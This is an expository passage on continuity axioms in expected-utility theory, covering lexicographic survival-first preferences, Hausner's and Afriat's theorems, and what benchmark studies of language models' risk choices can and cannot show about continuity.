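- Solvability: if P ≽ Q ≽ R, then some mixture of P and R ties with Q.
- Mixture continuity: for all P, Q and R, the values of p for which pP + (1 − p)R ≽ Q form a closed set, and so do those for which Q ≽ pP + (1 − p)R. The mathematicians Israel Herstein and John Milnor introduced this condition in 1953.
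- Continuity under convergence of distributions: the ordering has no limit reversal when sequences of lotteries converge. With finitely many outcomes, lotteries converge when the probability of each outcome does.

Uyanik and Khan class mixture continuity and the Archimedean axiom as scalar continuity, because both use only the closeness of numbers between 0 and 1. Terminology varies. In *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, for example, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989) call solvability the "Archimedean axiom".

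Continuity under convergence of distributions implies mixture continuity, because the mixtures converge when p does. Mixture continuity implies solvability by the argument used for Wold's diagonal. If P ≽ Q ≽ R, the two closed sets must overlap, and for any p in both sets the mixture of P and R is indifferent to Q.

Given independence, solvability implies the Archimedean axiom. If P ≻ Q ≻ R and some mixture of P and R ties with Q, then slightly raising the probability of P makes the mixture better than Q, and slightly lowering it makes the mixture worse. The Archimedean axiom implies mixture continuity, because it yields an expected-utility representation, and the expected utility of pP + (1 − p)R changes linearly with p. So these three conditions are equivalent for an ordering that satisfies independence. If there are finitely many outcomes, continuity under convergence of distributions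 is also equivalent to them, because expected utility is then a continuous function of the probabilities.

Without independence, all four conditions differ, as these rankings of lotteries over dinners show:

| Ranking | Archimedean | Solvable | Mixture continuous | Continuous under convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the chance of curry: positive fractions best, then 0, then irrational numbers | Yes | No | No | No |
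| By the chance of curry: above 1/2 best, then exactly 1/2, then below 1/2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| By the Genocchi–Peano function of the chances of curry and pizza, each minus 1/3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In the first ranking, every interval contains both rational and irrational numbers, so the Archimedean axiom holds. But any mixture of two lotteries with a positive chance of curry also has a positive chance of curry, so solvability fails. The Genocchi–Peano function is continuous along every straight line but not along a parabola, and the mixtures of two lotteries all lie on a straight line.

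Ghosh, Khan and Uyanik (2026) show in *On Continuity of Separately Convex Preferences and Correspondences* that a much weaker assumption than independence rules out cases like the third. The assumption is that, along every line parallel to an axis, the options at least as good as any given option form an unbroken segment, and so do the options no better than it. The Genocchi–Peano ranking violates this assumption because utility can rise and then fall along such a line.

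The equivalences also depend on completeness. Suppose two experts have different utility functions, and P ≽ Q exactly when both give P at least as high an expected utility as Q. Mixture continuity holds, but the Archimedean condition can fail. Let P, Q and R have expected utilities (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, −1). Then P ≻ Q ≻ R, yet no mixture of P and R with both probabilities positive is better than Q, because the second expert ranks every such mixture below Q. In *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) report a result similar to Schmeidler's: a transitive and reflexive relation that satisfies independence, mixture continuity and a slightly stronger Archimedean condition must be complete. The stronger condition is that if P ≻ Q, then mixing P with a small enough chance of any third lottery leaves it better than Q.

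### An agent that puts survival first

Suppose an agent ranks lotteries by the probability of survival and uses expected money only to break ties, with death counting as $0. The obvious place to look for a limit reversal is where two lotteries have exactly the same probability of survival.

Suppose an agent always prefers the lottery with the higher probability of survival, and compares money only when those probabilities are equal. Let Lₙ be the lottery in which the agent receives $1 with probability 1 − 1/n and dies otherwise. The agent prefers a sure $0 to Lₙ for every n, because the sure $0 guarantees survival. As n grows, Lₙ converges to a sure $1, which the agent prefers to a sure $0. The preference reverses in the limit, so the agent's preferences are not continuous.

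The same lotteries violate the Archimedean axiom. The agent prefers a sure $1 to a sure $0, and a sure $0 to death, but ranks every mixture of $1 and death with a positive chance of death below $0. The agent's preferences still satisfy independence. Mixing each of two lotteries with a third in the same proportion shrinks their differences in survival probability and expected money by the same factor. Neither difference changes sign, so the ranking stays the same.

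Giving death a very low utility doesn't reproduce this ranking. Suppose $0 has utility 0, $1 has utility 1 and death has utility −M. The expected utility of Lₙ is 1 − (M + 1)/n, which is positive once n exceeds M + 1. With M equal to a million, an agent with these utilities would accept a one-in-two-million risk of death for a dollar, which the survival-first agent would refuse.

Blume and colleagues describe a similar agent, from Chipman's work on investment, who first minimises the probability of bankruptcy and then maximises expected wealth. Chipman also tried to explain why people both gamble and buy insurance by considering an investor who first maximises the probability of reaching a target level of wealth.

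### Why no real-valued utility function works

A ranking of lotteries that isn't based on expected utility might still have a utility function of some other form. But if the ranking satisfies independence and violates the Archimedean axiom, no real-valued utility function can represent it. Fishburn gives this result as an exercise, stated in terms of order-separability.

Suppose A ≻ B ≻ C, but no mixture of A and C with both probabilities positive is better than B. For the survival-first agent, A, B and C could be a sure $1, a sure $0 and death. For each t strictly between 0 and 1, let Aₜ = tA + (1 − t)C and Bₜ = tB + (1 − t)C. In the example, the agent survives with probability t under either lottery, and a survivor gets $1 under Aₜ and $0 under Bₜ.

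1. By independence, Aₜ ≻ Bₜ. A utility function u would therefore give an interval of positive length from u(Bₜ) to u(Aₜ).
2. If s is greater than t, then Bₛ ≽ Aₜ. By assumption, B is at least as good as (t/s)A + (1 − t/s)C. Replace each of these by a mixture that gives it probability s and C probability 1 − s. The first becomes Bₛ, the second becomes Aₜ, and independence preserves the ranking.
3. The intervals for different values of t therefore can't overlap, except at endpoints. But there are uncountably many of them, which is impossible, as with the lexicographic ordering of the plane.

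The axiom can also fail because no mixture of A and C is worse than B. The same argument then works with mixtures that contain A in place of C. Neither argument depends on the number of outcomes.

An ordering of lotteries that satisfies independence has a real-valued utility function only if it satisfies the Archimedean axiom, and then it also has an expected-utility representation. Without independence, an ordering of lotteries can be discontinuous and still have a utility function, as can an ordering of options in general. Suppose an agent cares only whether the probability of survival is at least 99%. This ranking is discontinuous, but it has a utility function that assigns 1 to lotteries that meet the threshold and 0 to the rest. It violates independence because the agent prefers certain survival to certain death, but is indifferent between them once each is mixed fifty-fifty with death,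 since the resulting survival probabilities of 50% and 0% are both below 99%.

Without independence, the Archimedean axiom doesn't guarantee a utility function either. Fishburn's counterexample ranks lotteries over two outcomes based on p, the probability of one of them. For each irrational p above 1/2, the lottery with probability p ranks immediately above the one with probability 1 − p, which creates uncountably many jumps.

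### Hausner's theorem

The survival-first agent can still have a utility function whose values are vectors. According to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025), von Neumann and Morgenstern briefly considered lexicographic utility in the 1947 edition of their book. Melvin Hausner developed the theory in 1954. His theorem assumes completeness, transitivity and independence, but not the Archimedean axiom.

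For finitely many outcomes, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) states the theorem as an equivalence. An ordering satisfies these three axioms exactly when there is a finite list of utility functions u₁, …, u_K such that the ordering ranks lotteries by comparing their vectors of expected utilities lexicographically. If one utility function is enough, this is ordinary expected utility.

The survival-first agent needs two utility functions. Both assign 0 to death. The first assigns 1 to any amount of money, and the second assigns each amount its number of dollars.

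| Lottery | Probability of survival | Expected money |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0 | 0 |
| Lₙ | 1 − 1/n | 1 − 1/n |
| Sure $0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sure $1 | 1 | 1 |

Chipman's theorem shows that every preference ordering can be represented by a lexicographically ordered vector of utilities. Hausner's theorem adds that, under independence, each component can be an expected utility. This requires independence to hold for indifference as well as strict preference. In the ordinary expected utility theorem, Fishburn assumes it only for strict preference, since the Archimedean axiom then extends it to indifference. Without that axiom, Hausner had to assume independence for indifference separately.

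Blume and colleagues sketch a geometric proof. They describe each lottery over n outcomes by the probabilities of the first n − 1, which determine the last. By independence, the ranking of P and Q depends only on P − Q. To see this, suppose P − Q = R − S and P ≻ Q. Mixing P and Q equally with S gives P/2 + S/2 ≻ Q/2 + S/2. But P/2 + S/2 is the same lottery as Q/2 + R/2, so independence gives R ≻ S.

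The differences P − Q for which P ≻ Q, together with their positive multiples, form a convex set by independence. The set doesn't contain zero, because no lottery is better than itself. Some flat surface through zero therefore has the whole set on one side, though some members may lie on the surface. The direction perpendicular to the surface gives u₁. A difference P − Q lies on the surface when P and Q have the same expected u₁, and repeating the argument for these differences gives u₂. Each step reduces the dimension by at least one, so n outcomes need at most n − 1 utility functions.

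The later functions are less determinate than the first. We can add any multiple of u₁ to u₂ without changing the ranking, because the agent consults u₂ only when expected values of u₁ are equal. In Blume and colleagues' version of the bankruptcy example, u₂ assigns bankruptcy a value of −1, but −1,000 would represent the same preferences, since u₁ captures all the aversion to bankruptcy.

With infinitely many outcomes, the vectors may need infinitely many components. McCarthy and colleagues prove a general version for any set of options that can be mixed like the points of a convex set, and note that a single real-valued component is enough exactly when the Archimedean axiom holds. They describe the levels in terms of relative size, so for the survival-first agent, the difference between $1 and $0 is infinitesimal compared with the difference between $0 and death. Even an arbitrarily small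 chance of avoiding death outweighs an almost certain extra dollar.

### Deriving continuity from indifference

Each additional level in Hausner's vector leaves fewer ties between lotteries. If the only outcomes are death, $0 and $1, the survival-first agent is never indifferent between two different lotteries, because lotteries with the same survival probability and the same expected money must give each outcome the same probability. Bauch (2025) uses this connection in *Independence and indifferent points imply continuity* to derive continuity from the existence of enough ties.

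For three outcomes, Bauch's axiom requires only that the agent be indifferent between two different lotteries. Together with completeness, transitivity and independence, this implies an expected-utility representation. So if an agent satisfies those three axioms and judges pizza exactly as good as a 0.7 chance of curry and a 0.3 chance of salad, as in the earlier example, the agent's preferences are continuous over all lotteries over the three dinners.

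The proof represents lotteries over three outcomes as points in a triangle. By independence, if two points tie, all points of the triangle on the line through them tie. Any two points on a parallel line also tie, because the ranking of two lotteries depends only on the difference between them. The triangle therefore consists of parallel lines of tied lotteries. If the lines don't all tie with each other, the ranking improves steadily from one side of the triangle to the other. The lotteries better than a given one are then those on one side of its line, and they form an open set.

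For n + 1 outcomes, the axiom requires n tied lotteries that don't all lie in a flat set of dimension lower than n − 1. With four outcomes, this means three tied lotteries that aren't all on one line. If the survival-first agent could also win $2, a sure $1 would tie with a fifty-fifty lottery between $0 and $2. But the lotteries tied with any given one would all lie on a single line, so the axiom would fail.

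Without independence, having enough ties is weaker than the usual continuity conditions. In Bauch's example, the agent ranks lotteries lexicographically, starting with the probability of the first outcome, except that all lotteries giving this outcome a probability of exactly 1/2 are tied. These ties are enough to satisfy the axiom, but the lexicographic ranking of the other lotteries violates all the usual conditions.

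### Unbounded prizes and bounded utility

With infinitely many outcomes, continuity under convergence of distributions is stronger than the Archimedean axiom, even for an agent that satisfies independence. Under the usual definition, lotteries Pₙ converge to P if, for every bounded continuous function v of the outcome, the expected value of v under Pₙ converges to its expected value under P.

An agent that maximises expected money prefers a 1/n chance of 2n dollars to a sure $1 for every n, because the lottery's expected value is $2. But as n grows, these lotteries converge to a sure $0. For any bounded continuous function v, the expected value of v is (1 − 1/n)v(0) + (1/n)v(2n), which approaches v(0) because v(2n) stays bounded while 1/n goes to zero. The agent prefers a sure $1 to a sure $0, so this is a limit reversal.

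The agent maximises expected utility and satisfies the Archimedean axiom. The axiom concerns mixtures of two fixed lotteries, whereas in the limit reversal the prize grows as its probability falls.

Risk aversion doesn't prevent the problem. If the utility of x dollars is the square root of x, a 1/n chance of 4n² dollars has expected utility 2 for every n, more than the utility of a sure $1. Whenever utility has no upper bound, we can choose prizes large enough to offset their shrinking probabilities. If it has no lower bound, increasingly bad outcomes produce the same problem in reverse.

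With bounded utility, this is no longer possible. Suppose x dollars have utility x/(1 + x), which never reaches 1. A 1/n chance of 2n dollars has expected utility 2/(2n + 1), and a sure $1 has utility 1/2. The agent prefers the lottery when n is 1, since it then pays $2 for certain, but prefers the sure $1 for every larger n. The agent would not give up a sure $1 for any lottery that pays a prize with probability 1/2 or less and $0 otherwise, however large the prize.

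Utility must also be continuous. An agent who gets utility 1 from having at least $700, and 0 otherwise, has bounded utility and satisfies the Archimedean axiom. But for every n, the agent prefers a 50% chance of $700 to a sure 700 − 1/n dollars, while preferring a sure $700, the limit of those sure amounts, to the 50% chance.

Hosoya (2023), in *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions*, proves that an ordering of lotteries that each have finitely many possible prizes satisfies independence and continuity under convergence of distributions exactly when it has an expected-utility representation with a bounded and continuous utility function. Hosoya considers this notion of continuity too strong for economics because it rules out standard unbounded utility functions such as the square root and the logarithm.

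One alternative is to change the notion of convergence. If expected money must converge too, the 1/n chances of 2n dollars no longer converge to a sure $0, because their expected value remains $2. David Dillenberger and R. Vijay Krishna proved a representation theorem with this kind of convergence in 2014, using a function that limits how fast utility may grow. Hosoya objects that a function suited to one agent's utility may not suit another's, so the notion of convergence would depend on the preferences whose continuity it is supposed to test.

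Hosoya's own condition, sequential continuity, keeps the usual convergence but applies it to limited ranges of prizes. It requires a sequence of closed sets of prizes, each inside the interior of the next, that together contain every prize. The ordering must have no limit reversal among lotteries whose prizes all come from the same set. For the agent that maximises expected money, the sets can be the amounts from $0 to $1, from $0 to $2 and so on. The earlier limit reversal doesn't violate the condition, because the prizes of 2n dollars eventually exceed the largest amount in any such set. Hosoya proves that independence and sequential continuity hold exactly when the ordering has an expected-utility representation with a continuous utility function, bounded or not.

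Hosoya extends this theorem to some lotteries with infinitely many possible prizes, such as those whose prizes are amounts of money within a fixed range. The theorem can't extend to all lotteries, because an unbounded utility function may not give every lottery a finite expected utility. The standard example is the St Petersburg lottery, which pays $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite.

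Treating infinity as another possible expected value would violate two of the axioms. A fifty-fifty mixture of the St Petersburg lottery and a sure $1 would tie with a fifty-fifty mixture of the lottery and a sure $0, because both have infinite expected value. This violates independence, since $1 is better than $0. Any positive chance of the lottery, with $0 otherwise, would also be better than a sure $1, which violates the Archimedean axiom. An agent with bounded utility avoids both problems because every lottery then has a finite expected utility.

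## What finite observations can show about continuity

A limit reversal consists of infinitely many comparisons, but anyone who studies a real agent observes only finitely many. If the observed choices fit any preference ordering, they also fit a continuous one. So finite data can reveal a preference cycle, but they can't show that an agent's preference ordering is discontinuous.

### Fitting a continuous ordering to finite data

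Suppose we observe an agent's choices among finitely many options in a metric space, and some preference ordering accounts for all of them. We can give each observed option a positive whole-number utility by counting the observed options that are no better than it, including itself. To extend these utilities to the whole space, let r be half the smallest distance between two observed options. Around each observed option, let utility fall steadily from that option's value to 0 at distance r, and let it be 0 everywhere else. The regions where utility is positive don't overlap, so the function is continuous and preserves every observed comparison.

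Suppose an agent orders the plane lexicographically, and we observe that it prefers (1/n, 0) to (0, 1) for every n from 1 to 100, and (0, 1) to (0, 0). The continuous function 101x₁ + x₂ fits all these observations, even though they look like the start of a limit reversal. It gives (1/100, 0) a utility of 1.01, (0, 1) a utility of 1 and (0, 0) a utility of 0. Observing the choice at n = 102 would rule this function out, but a larger weight on x₁ would fit that choice too.

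Finite data can't establish continuity on their own either. If other options converge to an option z outside the data, we can raise z's utility above that of every other option. The best observed option is still at least as good as every other option near z, but z is better than that option. This creates a limit reversal without changing any observed comparison.

### Afriat's theorem

The clearest case is a record of purchases. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) sets out a theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967. Suppose a shopper faces prices pₜ on occasion t and spends the whole budget on the bundle xₜ. A bundle x then costs pₜ·x. If the shopper could have afforded xₛ, the bundle bought on occasion s, the purchase reveals that xₜ is at least as good as xₛ. Chains of such comparisons reveal further preferences.

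The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that if xₜ is revealed at least as good as xₛ, then xₜ cost at least the whole budget on the occasion when the shopper bought xₛ. Otherwise the shopper could have bought xₜ and had money left over for something better still. According to Afriat's theorem, a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, monotone and concave utility function makes every purchase a best affordable bundle. (A function is concave if the utility of any mixture of two bundles is at least the corresponding average of their utilities.)

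Continuity comes free because of how the utility function is built. GARP holds exactly when there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for all s and t,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

Let U(x) be the smallest of the values uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) over all the occasions t.

- At a purchased bundle xₛ, the value for t = s is uₛ, and by the inequalities no other value is smaller. So U(xₛ) = uₛ.
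- If the shopper could afford x on occasion t, then pₜ·(x − xₜ) is at most 0, so U(x) is at most uₜ. No affordable bundle is better than the one the shopper bought.
- U is the minimum of finitely many linear functions, so it is continuous.

Dropping continuity does not help explain purchases that violate GARP. Suppose a shopper buys the bundle (0, 2) at prices (1, 2) and the bundle (2, 0) at prices (2, 1), spending $4 each time. Each time, the other bundle would have cost only $2. Under any utility function that fits these purchases, continuous or not, there are bundles that no small change would improve.

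A discontinuity can also be undetectable from purchases, even with a record from every possible budget. Someone who ranks bundles by milk, and uses eggs only to break ties, spends the whole budget on milk at any positive prices. So does someone whose utility is the number of litres of milk. The two shoppers buy the same bundle from every such budget, although the first shopper's ordering has no utility function and the second's has a continuous one.

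### How large a weight imitates absolute priority

The same difficulty arises when we observe comparisons directly. Take the survival-first agent again, who compares expected money, m, only when the probabilities of survival, s, are equal. Suppose that in every choice we observe, the survival probabilities are either equal or at least 0.01 apart, and that expected money runs from $0 to $100. Consider a second agent who maximises

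Ws + m,

where W is a fixed weight on survival. If two options have equal survival probabilities, both agents choose the one with more expected money. If they differ, the safer option gains at least 0.01W from survival and loses at most 100 from money. Whenever W is above 10,000, the gain is larger than the loss, so the agents make the same choice every time.

The bound is exact. Suppose one option gives a 95% chance of survival and no money, and another gives a 94% chance of survival and expected money of $100. With W = 10,001, their totals are 9,500.95 and 9,500.94, so the second agent takes the safer option. With W = 9,999, the totals are 9,499.05 and 9,499.06, so the agent takes the riskier one.

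The second agent is an expected-utility maximiser who gives death utility 0 and survival with x dollars utility W + x. Her preferences are continuous, unlike the survival-first agent's. To tell the two apart, we need trades with smaller changes in the probability of survival. With W = 10,001, she would accept a fall in that probability from 95% to 94.5% for an extra $100 in expected money, which the survival-first agent would refuse. If she refused, a W above 20,000 would explain it. Each refusal raises the lower bound on W, but no finite number of refusals makes it infinite. Accepting a single trade of survival for money would show that she does not put survival first, though her preferences might still be discontinuous elsewhere.

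This argument extends to any finite set of choices between lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Suppose the choices fit an ordering that satisfies independence. By Hausner's theorem, a finite list of expected utilities, compared lexicographically, represents that ordering on lotteries over the outcomes involved. If each utility in the list gets a large enough weight relative to the next, their weighted sum ranks every observed pair correctly and is itself an expected utility. Therefore, even if we assume independence, finitely many choices between such lotteries can't refute the Archimedean axiom.

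### When other axioms give continuity testable content

When options have several attributes, continuity combined with other axioms can have testable consequences. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, gives an example with three attributes, each of which can be any real number. One of the other axioms is coordinate independence, which means that if two options have the same level of some attribute, changing that level equally in both leaves their ranking unchanged.

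Suppose an observer finds these preferences:

- (−1, 0, 0) ∼ (0, −1, 0)
- (1, −1, 0) ∼ (−1, 1, 0)
- (1, 0, 0) ≻ (0, 1, 0)
- (−1, 0, 1) ≻ (0, 0, 0) ≻ (−1, 0, 0)

The observations contain no cycle and don't violate coordinate independence. They fit a continuous ordering, as any consistent finite data do, but they don't fit any continuous ordering that also satisfies coordinate independence.

To see why, start with the last line. As the third attribute rises from 0 to 1, the option (−1, 0, c) goes from worse than (0, 0, 0) to better. If the ordering is continuous, there is a level c at which (−1, 0, c) ∼ (0, 0, 0). The rest follows by changing shared levels:

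1. The first observed tie gives (0, −1, c) ∼ (−1, 0, c), so (0, −1, c) ∼ (0, 0, 0). Changing the shared first level to 1 gives (1, −1, c) ∼ (1, 0, 0).
2. The second observed tie gives (1, −1, c) ∼ (−1, 1, c).
3. Changing the shared second level in (−1, 0, c) ∼ (0, 0, 0) to 1 gives (−1, 1, c) ∼ (0, 1, 0).

Together these imply that (1, 0, 0) ∼ (0, 1, 0), but the observer found a strict preference.

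In Wakker's example, the agent notices only whether each attribute is positive, zero or negative. The third attribute counts five times as much as either of the others, so raising it even slightly above 0 more than makes up for the −1, and no suitable c exists. The ordering satisfies coordinate independence but violates continuity. An observer certain of coordinate independence could infer the discontinuity from these few comparisons. Someone less certain could reject coordinate independence instead, because the proof applies it at a level c that nobody observed.

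The data also rule out an additive utility function, which adds up a separate value for each attribute, because the two ties would force (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) to have the same total. For three or more attributes that matter to the agent, each varying over a connected set, Wakker proves that a preference ordering has a continuous additive utility function exactly when it satisfies continuity and coordinate independence. Someone who checked each axiom separately against the data would find no violation and might wrongly conclude that an additive utility function fits.

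One remedy is to strengthen the other axioms. Wakker reports that Fuhrken and Richter replaced coordinate independence with all the "cancellation axioms", which directly exclude patterns like the one above. Continuity then adds nothing testable, but the list of cancellation axioms is infinite, so testing them all is difficult.

Wakker prefers to replace continuity with a solvability condition, which supplies levels like c, and an Archimedean axiom for attributes, which rules out infinitely large differences in value. Only solvability adds testable content in this setting, so the replacement makes it easier to see what the data test. Wakker notes, however, that in an example by Narens an Archimedean axiom does add testable content to other axioms.

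### Sweeping a probability

Two studies from 2026 give language models a score for continuity. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. In a sample question from the continuity test, the model is told to maximise its monetary gain and choose between a sure $20 and a lottery that pays $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise. It must answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent". The probability p runs from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points, giving 21 questions. A model gets full marks if its preference switches once, and loses marks if it switches more often.

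Models that generated reasoning before answering complied with the axioms more often than models that answered directly. But the number of switches reveals little about continuity, as four hypothetical choosers show:

| Chooser | Takes the lottery when the chance of $30 is | Switches | Continuous preferences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected money | above 50% | 1 | Yes |
| Minimises the chance of $10, then maximises expected money | 100% | 1 | No |
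| Maximises the chance of $30, then expected money | 5% or more | 1 | No |
| Has a utility that rises and falls smoothly with the chance of $30 | 55–60%, or 80% or more | 3 | Yes |

The second chooser refuses any risk of the worse prize. It prefers $30 to $20 and $20 to $10, but no lottery with a positive chance of $10 is better than $20, so it violates the Archimedean axiom. It still switches only once, between 95% and 100%. The fourth chooser has continuous preferences but loses marks because a higher chance of the better prize sometimes makes the lottery worse, which violates independence. The test therefore measures whether a model responds consistently to rising probabilities, which is worth knowing but is a different property from continuity.

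An answer of "Indifferent" could be more informative than a switch. By Bauch's theorem, if an ordering of lotteries over three outcomes satisfies independence, a single tie between two different lotteries makes the ordering continuous. So if a model really were indifferent at 50%, and we assumed independence for all lotteries over these prizes, continuity would follow. But it is hard to know whether the model's answer reflects a tie. Tak and colleagues print an example in which Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, has to choose between $20 and $30 while pretending to be angry. It answers "Indifferent", reasoning that it is too angry to care about the choice.

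Another of their experiments produced what looks like an absolute priority for safety. Qwen-3-4B chose between a sure amount S and a gamble that paid a larger amount with a probability from 30% to 70% and nothing otherwise. The gamble's expected value ranged from 15% below S to 15% above it. Without an emotional prompt, the model switched sharply to gambling where the gamble's expected value equaled S. When prompted to act as if afraid, it almost never gambled.

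An agent with an ordinary continuous utility function could also refuse every one of these gambles. If a gamble pays out with probability p and its expected value is 1.15 times the sure amount S, the prize is 1.15S/p. For an agent whose utility is the square root of the amount, the gamble's expected utility is √(1.15p) times the utility of S. Because p is never above 0.7, this factor is at most 0.90, so the agent prefers the sure amount. The frightened model's refusals are strong evidence of risk aversion, but they don't show that it would refuse even the smallest risk.

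### Probing paths between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models that answered without a reasoning step, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and seven open-weight models. Each question described two portfolios by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk, and the model had to reply with a single letter. Expected returns ranged from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%.

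For the continuity test, they took three portfolios that the model ranked a ≻ b ≻ c and compared b with portfolios on the straight line from c to a. If preferences are continuous, some portfolio on the line must tie with b. For the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, they tested eight points on each line. At each point they computed the log odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the model picks the portfolio on the line to the probability that it picks b. The log odds are zero at a tie. They calculated the log odds from internal scores for open-weight models and estimated them from 25 answers per question for the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

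Buchanan and Foster acknowledge that finitely many comparisons can't show whether an exact tie exists. They therefore give a path a score of 1 if the log odds are zero or below at some probed point and zero or above at another. Each of the twelve models averaged 1.000. When they tried two other wordings on the open-weight models, the only lower score was 0.975, for Llama 3.1 (8B).

A chooser with discontinuous preferences can also pass this test. Suppose it ranks portfolios by expected return and uses risk only to break ties, preferring less. Each probe on the path from (4%, 10%) to (12%, 20%), where the first number is the return and the second the standard deviation, is compared with (8%, 25%). If the eight probes are evenly spaced, the first four have returns between 4.9% and 7.6%, so the chooser rejects them. The last four have returns between 8.4% and 11.1%, so it chooses them. The log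 odds therefore change sign, and the path scores 1.

Yet no portfolio on the path ties with (8%, 25%). Those with returns below 8% are worse, and those above 8% are better. The one at exactly 8% has a standard deviation of 15%, so it is better by the tie-break. The portfolios just before this point form a limit reversal, since they are all worse than (8%, 25%) while their limit is better.

A chooser with continuous preferences can also fail. Suppose all the standard deviations are 20%, the path runs from a return of 2% to one of 18%, and the comparison portfolio returns 17%. The chooser is indifferent at 17%, but the last of eight evenly spaced probes returns only 16.2%. The chooser therefore prefers the comparison portfolio to all eight, and the path scores 0.

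The lowest continuity scores in the study came from models that Buchanan and Foster had trained to follow a continuous utility function. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B), which had scored 1.000 before training, to rank portfolios almost entirely by expected return, with a very small penalty for risk. A function of the intended form then accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the model's log odds, but the model's continuity score fell to 0.933 because the log odds never crossed zero on two paths. Two otherwise identical versions, trained to respond more strongly to the same differences in utility, scored 0.740 and 0.783.

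The order of the options also affects the answers near a tie, where a limit reversal would have to appear. Buchanan and Foster asked the open-weight models each question in both orders and counted how often a model picked the option in the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 pairs of questions where one portfolio had both a higher return and less risk. It happened in 14% of pairs where higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% where the two portfolios had equal estimated utility.

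The continuity score averages the log odds over the two orders to remove this effect. But a model that picks whichever option is listed first 88% of the time in both orders would also have an average of zero, so a zero average doesn't mean the model is indifferent in either order.

Asking whether a language model's preferences are continuous raises a more basic problem. A prompt has a limited length, so it can describe only finitely many different portfolios, and every ordering of finitely many options is continuous under ordinary distance. A discontinuity could exist only in an ordering that extends the model's choices to portfolios no prompt can describe exactly, and both continuous and discontinuous extensions would fit the same answers.

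### Whether there is a utility function to find

Continuity is therefore not the main obstacle to giving a language model a utility function. For finitely many options, completeness and transitivity are enough, but a model's answers may not meet these conditions. When Buchanan and Foster compared three portfolios pairwise, the share of chains without a cycle ranged from 85.7% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 100% for several other models. Adding a clearly inferior third portfolio also changed the odds between the original two in every model. The strength of a preference between two options thus depends on which other options are available, though the ranking may not change.

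Andrews argues that researchers should test whether a utility function exists before trying to estimate one. Andrews notes that continuity conditions place no restrictions on preferences over finitely many options, so the proposed tests use results like Afriat's, which give necessary and sufficient conditions for a utility function to fit finite data. If a model's purchases satisfy GARP, no further test of the same purchases can rule out that it is maximising some utility function. In 2015, Echenique and Saito proved a similar theorem for choices under uncertainty, about agents who maximise expected utility using their own probabilities. Andrews found no study that had applied the test this theorem provides to language models.

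Andrews reports that in 2023 Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods in tasks about risk, time, social preferences and food. They measured its consistency with GARP by how far the budgets must shrink before all violations disappear, where 1 means no shrinking. The average scores were above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people achieve in comparable experiments. Andrews cautions that tests with only two goods and few budgets may miss violations that richer tests would find. Wen later found that giving models professional roles, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made their choices much less consistent with GARP. A utility function that fits a model's choices in one role may therefore not fit its choices in another.

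Mazeika and colleagues' 2025 research programme, "utility engineering", aims to measure and control the objectives implicit in a model's behaviour. This requires the model to behave coherently enough for such objectives to exist. They found that larger models mostly satisfied the expected-utility axioms. But in 2026 Ajayi and colleagues found substantial incoherence in stress tests, and Andrews considers the original finding contested.

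Many utility functions would fit even perfectly coherent answers. For the survival-first agent, any weight above 10,000 fits choices between risks at least one percentage point apart. An estimate of 10,001 would predict that the agent accepts a half-point fall in its chance of survival for $100, while an estimate of 50,000 would predict that it refuses.

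## Whether rational preferences must be continuous

The survival-first agent's preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence, but they violate the Archimedean axiom. If rationality requires continuity over lotteries, she is still irrational. Philosophers disagree about whether it does, and most of their arguments concern small risks of terrible outcomes.

### Two dollars, one dollar and death

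Suppose an agent prefers two dollars to one dollar, and one dollar to death. The Archimedean axiom implies that some risk of death is small enough to be worth taking for the extra dollar. Many people think it would be reasonable to refuse every such risk. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz write in *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005) that practically every decision theory textbook mentions an objection of this kind.

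The axiom allows the acceptable risk of death to be arbitrarily small, because death can have any finite utility, however low. A common reply to the objection, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find in a textbook by Resnik, is that taking a risk of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ for a small gain may not be unreasonable.

Another reply is that people take such risks all the time. They cross busy streets to hunt for bargains and drive without a seat belt. Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, imagines someone who crosses a road again to pick up a dropped £5 note. If the crossing carried a one-in-ten-million risk of death, ten million people who did this would together collect £50 million, and on average one of them would die.

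Arrhenius and Rabinowicz answer that even if taking the risk is reasonable, rationality requires the axiom only if refusing the risk is unreasonable. Stefánsson adds that the possibility of death may not occur to people who cross the road, in which case they haven't weighed it against the money. The everyday cases still count against anyone who knowingly takes such risks and also claims to put survival first.

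A harder objection, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz credit to Magnus Jiborn, concerns repeated refusals. Suppose an agent gets a million offers of a dollar, each with a one in 10¹⁵ risk of death. Accepting them all would bring in a million dollars at a total risk of about one in a billion. If she thinks this is a good bargain overall but refuses each offer because she thinks a dollar isn't worth any risk, she ends up with nothing. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that a refusal can be reasonable as an isolated decision even if it would be unreasonable as a general policy. That helps an agent who gets the offer once. The survival-first agent doesn't need the reply, because she would refuse the million dollars too. The objection is a problem for the more moderate agent, who would risk death for a large gain but never for a small one.

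### From small steps to large ones

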